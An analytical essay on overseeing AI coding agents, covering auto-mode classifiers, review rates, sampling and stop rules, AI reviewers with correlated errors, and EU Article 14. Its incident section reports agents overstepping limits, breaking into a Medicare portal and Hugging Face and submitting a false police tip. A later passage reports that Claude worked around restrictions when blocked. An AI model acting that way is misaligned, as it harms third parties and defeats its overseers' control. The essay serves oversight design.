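The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted database and knew less about what belonged there. Developers at work might catch more harmful actions. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test result, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used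 manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier is better than a person approving commands in a hurry, but it does not show how the classifier compares with a careful engineer who knows the system.

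### From approval to interruption

By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These users had moved from approving each action, or review by consent, to something closer to review by exception, or to no review at all if they were not watching.

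Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

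Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift towards active monitoring. That is reasonable, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if users were no more vigilant, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. The 9 per cent interruption rate therefore doesn't measure what share of problems users caught, or how often they stepped in before a harmful action rather than after it.

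People were least involved in the tasks that were hardest to check. Anthropic also studied actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some kind of human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of those on highly complex ones. This drop is partly unavoidable because long tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

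Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A hurried reviewer can use these questions to see where to look, whereas SKYNET's analysts had only a score. But the questions help only when the model recognizes that it is uncertain. If it confidently misunderstands a task, it issues commands without asking.

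Some developers instead check an agent's work more closely when mistakes would matter more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back and checks each review himself. Kai is one satisfied user in a company's marketing, but his habit resembles the American rule that reserves vetting for risky targets.

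### Almost three months before anyone told them

Two agents did harm or gave false information on government websites in mid-2026, apparently without anyone approving each step. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained both public and non-public files. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case.

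| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's action | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company notifies the organisation | 10 September | 7 October |
| Delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the first delay had two parts. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Detection therefore took up to 54 days, and at least another 29 passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to detection. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

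In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted data. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police in the Philadelphia case found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the site's spam handling stopped the tip only after it had got past Anthropic's own controls. A more convincing false tip might have taken up a detective's time.

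In a third case, the victim noticed the attack before the agents' developer did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the main part of the attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

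These delays can't be compared directly with the minutes that missile-warning officers had, because the officers were watching screens for one kind of event, while OpenAI was searching an enormous archive for actions it had not anticipated. If a search of two billion runs wrongly flagged one in a million, reviewers would have to read 2,000 false alarms. They can find an error in a complete log, but only if they search it with some idea of what to look for.

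### If flaw reports arrive faster than repairs

OpenAI's email to Services Australia in effect reported a software flaw, and staff took five days to confirm it. An AI system that searched many programs for flaws could send far more reports than people could check at that pace. Suppose such a system reported 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, and a public list later marked 200 of those flaws as fixed.

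The other 96 per cent would not all be false alarms, because some reports may be correct but still waiting, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws before anyone updated the list. The precision would be unknown, as it was for the unused truck detections in Laos.

If each of the remaining 4,800 reports took two hours to check, checking them all would take 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Many maintainers would share this work, but they would also have to write and test the repairs. Showing that most of the findings are real would therefore not answer a complaint about workload. If 90 per cent were real, maintainers would have 4,320 flaws to repair and 480 false reports to rule out. If the share were lower, they would have fewer repairs to make but would spend more time checking false reports.

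A nominated target stays unharmed while it waits for review, but a real software flaw left in the queue remains open to any attacker who finds it. Maintainers who slow down to check each report properly are therefore taking a risk, although a hasty repair can break software that people depend on.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which might be able to check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code. All nine used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five different models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

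In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient.

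The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would do on another task.

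Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to record from the transcripts whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that patients were being harmed, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

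That analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours. The link was also weaker in the recommender task. A team that kept costs down was following one of its instructions, since the goals conflicted. The study measures how far teams depart from what a single agent would choose, and those departures are not necessarily mistakes.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A shared chat closed most of the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, worked better, raising the average sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A lead and a written safety specification together raised it by 32. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making the agents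 more cautious, since they tested no more than before.

The result resembles Commander Carlson's silence on the Sides, when he assumed that the better-equipped ship had better information. A person who approves the team's eight pieces of code one by one could miss a failure that appears only when the whole program runs on patients' records, because each piece may be correct on its own. The study covered only Claude models and did not test human reviewers.

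### How agents differ from targeting systems

An agent's owner can usually make it wait for human review. Delaying a deletion by ten minutes so that someone can read it rarely does harm, whereas a Patriot crew that waits for certainty may be killed. Agent reviewers are under pressure mostly because of queues and the wish to get more done, so the missile-defence argument for letting a system act unless someone objects seldom applies.

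Unlike a strike, many agent actions can also be undone. In Anthropic's study of nearly a million actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine properly. But a model made this estimate by looking at actions one at a time, and an action can do irreversible harm without appearing to change anything. The Medicare agent, for example, mostly read files, and that exposure can't be undone.

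Logging is a clearer advantage. Anthropic found some of its agents' break-ins by going back over more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Air Force could not return to a jungle road months later to check whether a rejected signal had been a truck. Developers can also plant a false command and count how many people catch it, as Anthropic did. This gives them a catch rate, which nearly every military record lacks.

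The person reviewing an agent often has another advantage over a targeting analyst, who cannot be certain whether a shape is a launcher. Whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions depends on what the user wanted, which the user knows. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, it correctly identified a command as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who reads the command should do better on these cases. The paid testers could not show this advantage because they were not working on their own projects.

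Agents are also harder to check because their tasks are more varied. Patriot crews had to tell only a few kinds of flying object apart, and the Army still struggled to train them to do it. An agent may edit code, move money and fill in a police form in the same afternoon. The Philadelphia tip was an ordinary form submission, harmful only because of what the form was for. Reviewers can't practise on every kind of mistake, and a test set of 52 past cases can't represent future ones.

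Agents also respond to rejection, unlike a lorry that an analyst has dismissed. Anthropic reports that in most of the incidents it disclosed in October, Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Repeated attempts weaken any check that sometimes fails. If a classifier missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and three attempts were independent, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because the attempts would be similar, but the calculation shows why a tool should stop after several refusals instead of judging each new attempt afresh.

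Finally, one model may run in thousands of copies. Human analysts make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice an error. Copies of a model can all misread an instruction in the same way at once, and a classifier from the same company may share the weakness. Patriot batteries had the same problem because they all ran the same software. However, a correction can reach every copy of a model at once, whereas the Patriot units in Kuwait never heard about the false missiles in Jordan.

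## Setting up oversight for a fast AI agent pipeline

Suppose that a company's agents propose 5,000 actions a day, and that every action needs approval from one of four reviewers, who each work six hours a day. These figures, like all the others for this company, are assumed. The reviewers have 24 hours between them, or about 17 seconds per action. In that time a person can read a short command, but can't find out whether the files it deletes belong to somebody else. To spend three minutes on each action, the company would need 42 reviewers. If it can't hire that many, it has to change what it sends to the four reviewers and how they review it.

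### Limiting output to what people can check

Air traffic control limits the number of aircraft to what controllers can handle. CANSO's *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air navigation services, quotes the international rule, which requires flow management wherever traffic exceeds, or is likely to exceed, the control service's declared capacity. SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)* explains that this capacity is the number of aircraft that may enter a piece of airspace in a given time.

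EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) describes how Europe manages traffic into crowded airspace. When flight plans show too many aircraft heading for the same airspace, staff set an hourly rate. At 28 flights an hour for four hours, a computer creates 112 slots about two minutes apart. It assigns each flight a slot, calculates when the flight must take off, and sends that time to the airline and the control tower two hours before the plane is due to leave its gate. The plane then waits on the ground instead of circling. The computer also reserves about 5 per cent of the slots for flights whose plans change late.

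A company can do the same with agents by setting a review rate its reviewers can sustain. An agent requests a review slot before it starts a risky task, and works on something else if none is free. This limits the number of candidates, which drove up escaped errors in the earlier arithmetic. It also spreads the candidates out so that reviewers don't face a rush at eleven o'clock.

A cap fails if the traffic doesn't match the plan. The French ecology ministry's *Air traffic flow management* (2018) describes "over-deliveries", in which controllers receive 10 per cent more traffic than the declared capacity because crews don't keep to the height, route or time they filed. An agent might also plan one database change and make twelve. The company should count actions when the agent tries to carry them out, not when it submits a plan.

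Managers can also abandon the cap when they are short of staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead reduced traffic in November 2025, when a government shutdown left controllers working without pay. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports by 4 per cent, rising to 10 per cent within a week. Airlines faced fines of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. Staffing recovered before the cut reached 10 per cent, so the FAA stopped at 6 per cent and then eased the cut to 3 per cent, according to its *Cancellation of Emergency Order*.

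Caps cause many cancellations and delays. Airlines cancelled more than 10,100 flights in the first six days of the American cap, Mahomet Daily reported, though some would have been cancelled anyway. In Europe, flow control caused 3.1 million minutes of delay in June 2026, or about three minutes per flight, according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026). But this disruption is visible. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026) attributed 66 per cent of that month's delay to limits on controller capacity and staffing, so managers can see where to add people. If controllers had instead watched each plane less closely, the delay reports would not have shown it.

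### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

A company can sort its agents' actions by how hard they are to undo, much as the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines on doubtful warnings but launched nothing. Payments, messages to customers, permanent deletions, changes to access rights and the reading of private records would need a person's approval first. If these make up 150 of the 5,000 actions, the other 4,850 go ahead without approval, and reviewers check a random 100 of them afterwards.

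| Work | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard-to-undo actions, before they happen | 150 | 6 | 900 |
| Random sample of the others | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Planted tests and follow-up | | | 240 |
| Total | | | 1,440 |

Nobody looks at the remaining 4,750 actions, so reviewers will miss any errors among them. Suppose 2 per cent of all actions are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers with 17 seconds catch 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, and that reviewers with three or six minutes catch 80 per cent.

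| Escaped errors a day | 17 seconds for every action | Sorted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Among the 150 hard-to-undo actions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Among the 4,850 others | 84 | 95 |

Sorting prevents two errors that are hard to undo but lets through about 12 more that are easy to undo. It therefore reduces the overall damage only if one hard-to-undo error does more damage than about six easy-to-undo ones. That is likely if the sorting is right, but an action that looks harmless by itself can do harm as part of a series. To address this, Anthropic's AI reviewer treats a chain of commands as one action and judges the contents of any script that an agent writes and then runs.

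The company should sort actions by its own rules, not by the agent's description of what it is doing, and should treat any action that fits no rule as hard to undo. It can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping a copy of anything deleted for 30 days, so that nobody has to spend six minutes reviewing each deletion.

### Separate data, and a block when data is missing

The missile-warning officers could check the computer's count against the sensors, but the staff who kept revalidating the school in Minab apparently started from the same wrong entry. When an agent proposes deleting old branches, the reviewer's screen should show the user's own words and a list of the branches, fetched directly from the server, with the name of whoever last worked on each one.

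A human reviewer can record a first judgement before seeing the agent's explanation. When Anthropic let its AI reviewer see the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on real cases of agents overstepping. When it saw only the actions, without the user's request, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. People may respond differently, but these results are a reason to show them the request and withhold the agent's arguments at first.

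Separate data costs money to collect and takes time to read. It may also be less separate than it looks, since two screens can show data from the same outdated database.

The bypassed alerts before the Minab strike suggest that a warning is not enough when data is old. A block stops the action until somebody supplies the missing fact. For example, the pipeline might refuse any deletion unless a check within the past hour found that nobody else was using the files. European air traffic flow control has a similar rule. If a flight faces a long delay under some restrictions, EUROCONTROL holds a provisional take-off time for 20 minutes. If the airline doesn't confirm in that time, the flight stays suspended and another flight can take the slot.

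Blocks will also stop correct actions just because their data is old. If they stop most of the day's work, staff will demand an override and soon use it by habit. Different kinds of data therefore need different age limits, and each override should record who used it and why. The override should also be a separate command so that nobody gives it by accident, as happened with the Patriot launchers in 2003. Staff can still defeat a block by changing the date on a record without checking it, so the random sample should include some refreshed records.

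### What a random sample can and cannot find

The Air Force rarely sent anyone to look at truck detections that it had rejected or not used, so it never learned how many were right. A random sample fills that gap. If 2 per cent of the 4,850 unreviewed actions are wrong, the chance that 100 checks include at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If a day's 100 checks turn up no errors, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is still about 3 per cent, or about 145 errors a day. At that rate, 100 checks would turn up no errors about one time in 20. After 20 days in a row with no errors found, the bound falls to 0.15 per cent, or about seven errors a day. This holds only if the agents and their tasks stay much the same, so the company should restart the count whenever it changes its model.

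Sampling is a poor way to find rare but seriously harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 100 actions a day will include one on fewer than one day in ten, so sampling can't replace the review of hard-to-undo actions.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see, which is unsafe given that the radiologists missed 30 per cent of planted cancers. The company can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some of its own. Adding 20 planted errors to the 150 hard-to-undo actions would take 120 of the 240 spare minutes, leaving the other 120 for following up what reviewers find. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the random sample, the chance of noticing at least one in that sample falls from 87 to 80 per cent, and the upper bound on the error rate after a day with no errors found rises to about 3.7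 per cent. The three-minute checks need planted errors too, since they may catch fewer errors.

Planting errors also makes them less rare. Reviewers see about 23 wrong actions in 170 instead of three in 150, which may help them notice errors. The tests take about 8 per cent of the reviewers' time. They fail if reviewers learn to spot the fakes, so the best material is the company's own past mistakes. The pipeline must also block planted commands from running, even if someone approves them.

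### Measuring outcomes, and deciding in advance when to stop

It is more useful to record how many actions people later had to reverse, how many complaints came in, and how much harm each error did than to track the approval rate. A company learns little about its reviewers from an approval rate of 97 per cent, just as the Air Force learned little from truck counts about whether its sensors were helping. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the severity of flagged sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates an agent that overstepped from one that obeyed a bad instruction.

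Outcome figures arrive late and include only the harm that somebody notices. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare break-in. If managers' bonuses depend on a low count, people may also stop reporting harm. The company should record the agent, the reviewer and the data behind each action so that it can trace errors to their source. The US military apparently lacks such records for Maven.

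A stop rule sets out in advance which outcomes will halt a system. Brian Hudson proposes one for war in the opinion piece *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Under his rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause.

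Such a rule would have made it harder to restrict the findings on Minab to a handful of officers while the bombing went on. But stopping can also put lives at risk, as it did when the US Air Force restricted Patriot launches in 2003. The owners of AI agents usually lose much less by stopping them.

Agents still have to stop carefully, because one that halts halfway through a database change may leave the database broken. Air traffic control again has a useful model. According to the French ecology ministry, an airport under a "zero rate" accepts no flights still on the ground elsewhere, but aircraft already in the air carry on. Agents could likewise start nothing new while finishing or reversing what they have begun.

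One serious harm should be enough to stop the pipeline. For ordinary errors, the number found in the random sample can trigger a stop. A higher threshold causes fewer unnecessary stops but misses more real increases in the error rate. Suppose the normal error rate is 0.5 per cent and the company checks 100 items each day, stopping if it finds two or more errors. It will stop on 9 per cent of normal days, and on 60 per cent of days if the error rate rises to 2 per cent. If it stops only at three or more errors, it will stop on 1.4 per cent of normal days and 32 per cent of days at the higher rate. The person who decides whether to restart the pipeline should not have an output target that the stop makes harder to meet.

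### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 5,000 actions without tiring, and in Anthropic's test it caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the reviewer, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The reviewer's miss rate on the whole set of attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

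In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded when the AI reviewer was on. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because such attempts succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on the company's latest models without it.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside stress test, reports a much worse result. The testers used 128 versions of four maintenance tasks, varying how vague each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81 per cent. Fixed rules allowed over a third of all the actions without sending them to the AI reviewer. On the rest, the miss rate was still 70 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on Anthropic's own cases. The test's requests were unusual, and another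 AI model did much of the grading, so 70 per cent is not a good estimate for everyday work. But the gap is large enough that companies should test an AI reviewer on errors they have planted themselves before relying on it.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. Using a different kind of model as the reviewer may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised grading models it tested. Shared training data, unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders could explain this.

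How much this matters depends on a formula in the work of Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models that each accept 10 per cent of the cases they should reject would both accept 1 per cent if their errors were independent. They would both accept about 3.3 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers. In this example, halving each model's error rate would reduce that figure to 1.4 per cent, while using more varied models to lower the correlation to 0.15 would reduce it only to 2.4 per cent.

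Their experiments with 15 openly available models support the same conclusion. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation, but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false. The test paired every false claim with a true one, so this share should be much lower where only 2 per cent of actions are wrong. But the models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to overlap more when one model judges another's work.

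The company can also test the AI reviewer with little effort, and without knowing the correct answers, by asking it two opposite questions at different times, such as whether a file is in use and whether it is unused. If the reviewer says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But a reviewer that is consistently wrong will still pass, so this test can't replace human checks on a random sample that includes actions the AI has approved.

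People can also check actions that the AI reviewer first flags and then clears. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second clears nearly all of them. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. At the assumed company, about 400 actions a day would be flagged and then cleared. If one in 1,000 of the company's actions were dangerous, this group would contain a dangerous one about every two days, a rate roughly seven times that among all the actions the AI reviewer lets through. Spending three minutes on each of the 400 would take most of the day's review time, so people could only check a sample. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the sevenfold figure is rough.

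### What slower review costs

Delay can do harm that the designers of a review system may never see. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports the airlines' trade association's estimate that European air traffic delays cost €16.1 billion between 2015 and October 2025. The estimate includes delays from strikes, and the airlines have an interest in a high number, but even half of it would be a lot of money. Anthropic reports that business users of its agents' auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though those users may have been more productive to begin with. Still, a company that sends everything to a person for review will finish less work, and some of the unfinished work will be security repairs.

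This objection is a good one against reviewing every action slowly, but it is weaker against reviewing 150 actions out of 5,000. A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents on average exceeds its cost. If a share $q$ of actions is wrong, reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, and each error does harm $H$, one review prevents harm of $qcH$ on average. Suppose a review costs $20, counting six minutes of the reviewer's time and the resulting delay. With 2 per cent of actions wrong and a catch rate of 80 per cent, the review pays if an error would cost more than $1,250. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong and the catch rate is the same, an error must cost more than $25,000 for the review to pay.

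The company can exempt some actions from waiting for review if a delay would be dangerous, but it should choose them in advance. Disabling a stolen password might qualify. Air traffic flow control should make similar exemptions for medical and rescue flights, according to SKYbrary. Staff will be tempted to call ordinary work urgent, so reviewers should check every exempted action afterwards.

### What Article 14 requires

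Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products (listed in Annex I) and systems for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal justice (listed in Annex III). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. The requirement would probably cover an agent that helps to decide asylum claims but not one that tidies up code.

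Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, to a degree that fits the risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

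Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It sets no minimum review time or catch rate, and no limit on actions per reviewer. If the assumed company's system were high-risk, the company could give its four reviewers all 5,000 actions, a training course and a stop button, and argue that it had complied. A regulator could answer that nobody can effectively oversee a system at 17 seconds per action, but would have to base that argument on the word "effectively" in the article.

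Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the company supplying the system has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, while the company using it controls their workload. Another article requires the company using the system to assign competent people, but suppliers may do no more to raise awareness than print a notice. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias to students only partly helped, which suggests that a notice could achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier want Article 14 to be read as requiring measures that work. They also warn that people who distrust a system too much will overrule correct decisions, harming the people those decisions affect.

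The Act also sets accuracy and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An auditor could sample those records, though Article 14 doesn't require anyone to do so.
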